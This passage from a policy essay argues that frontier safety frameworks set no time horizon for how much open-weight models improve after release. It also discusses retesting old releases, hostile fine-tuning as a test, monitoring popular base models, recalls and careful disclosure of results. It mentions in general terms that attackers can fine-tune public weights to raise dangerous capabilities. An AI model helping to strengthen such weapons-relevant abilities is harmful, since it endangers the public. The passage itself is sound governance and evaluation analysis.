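The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, deals directly with open weights but sets no horizon for them either. It says the margin of safety "has to be set differently" for open models, and that developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. It also requires developers to consider later modifications, but without a set horizon, two developers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about A.

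Most frameworks from the large American companies are built around closed models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September and Meta's Frontier AI Framework from July. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes such policies as if-then commitments. If tests show a model has crossed a threshold, the company must add certain safeguards, restrict access or keep the model private. The publisher of an open model can keep such a commitment only before release.

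An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closest to stating a period, calling for a new full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Six months was a reasonable interval between tests for a company that kept its weights private, but a developer who used the same period for an open release would be assuming that improvements after the sixth month didn't matter.

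Developers of open models also lack a common standard for deciding what is safe to publish. *Beyond the Binary* found in July 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. Without an agreed horizon, this could happen even if both companies used the same tests and threshold.

The starting score is also becoming harder to establish, which is another reason, besides longer horizons, to want a thicker margin. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had tested the model extensively, and it warned that current methods might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger.

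### Testing old releases again

A developer can retest an old open model with newer methods to learn how dangerous it has become. It can't recall the model, but it can use the results to warn defenders and set better safety margins for later releases.

Forecasts of growth are seldom checked against what happened. Suppose A's developer tests it again after a year. With new tools and prompts, the original weights score 103, and the best public derivative scores 106. The first 3 points of growth came from techniques that would probably improve newer models too. The other 3 came from further training of A, which newer models may not have had. If the developer also tests the newest open models with the same techniques, it can estimate how much A still adds. After several releases, it would have a record of how fast its models grow and how far off its forecasts were. The Code of Practice calls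 for developers to consider the accuracy of similar past assessments when they set a margin, and few developers can do that without such a record.

These tests have to include hostile fine-tuning because, as Tse and colleagues point out, asking a model questions shows only the minimum an attacker could get it to do. Even a thorough test can miss something. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

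Samwald and colleagues require developers to update their risk report on a model when its abilities change materially, for example through further training or new tools, or when much better test methods appear. They also require updates at least every six months, but only for a developer's most capable models on the market, unless a model's abilities haven't changed. Once a developer releases a more capable model, its older open models may no longer need the six-month updates, even though people may still be improving them.

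The Code's duty to monitor a model ends when the developer retires it from the market. People can keep using an open model after that, and the Code doesn't specify whether the original developer must keep monitoring it. Tracking every derivative would be impractical, but Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tunes, so regular tests of a few dozen popular models would cover most public fine-tunes. These tests would miss private derivatives and could miss a dangerous one made from an unpopular base model.

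A bad result can also affect newer models. Under the Code, a developer can skip some checks on a new model by showing that it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model" that has already passed. If the reference model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another one or carry out the skipped checks. A closed model that relied on the comparison could be restricted in the meantime, but an open model's weights would already be public.

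Tse and colleagues say the wider ecosystem has to respond if a published model would now count as an unacceptable risk under their framework. Hosting sites could remove the model and its most dangerous derivatives, software companies could speed up security fixes, and DNA suppliers could tighten their screening. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can order developers to recall models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall of an open model wouldn't reach the copies people already have.

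Testers also have to be careful about what they publish. If they announced that a certain three-year-old model can now help with a biological attack, attackers would know which model to look for, and the details of the test might show them how to improve it. Testers could give the results to defenders first, as Z.ai did when it warned organisations about security holes before publishing GLM-5.3. But Z.ai could wait to publish because it still controlled the weights. An old model's weights are already public, so attackers may find the improvement themselves at any time.
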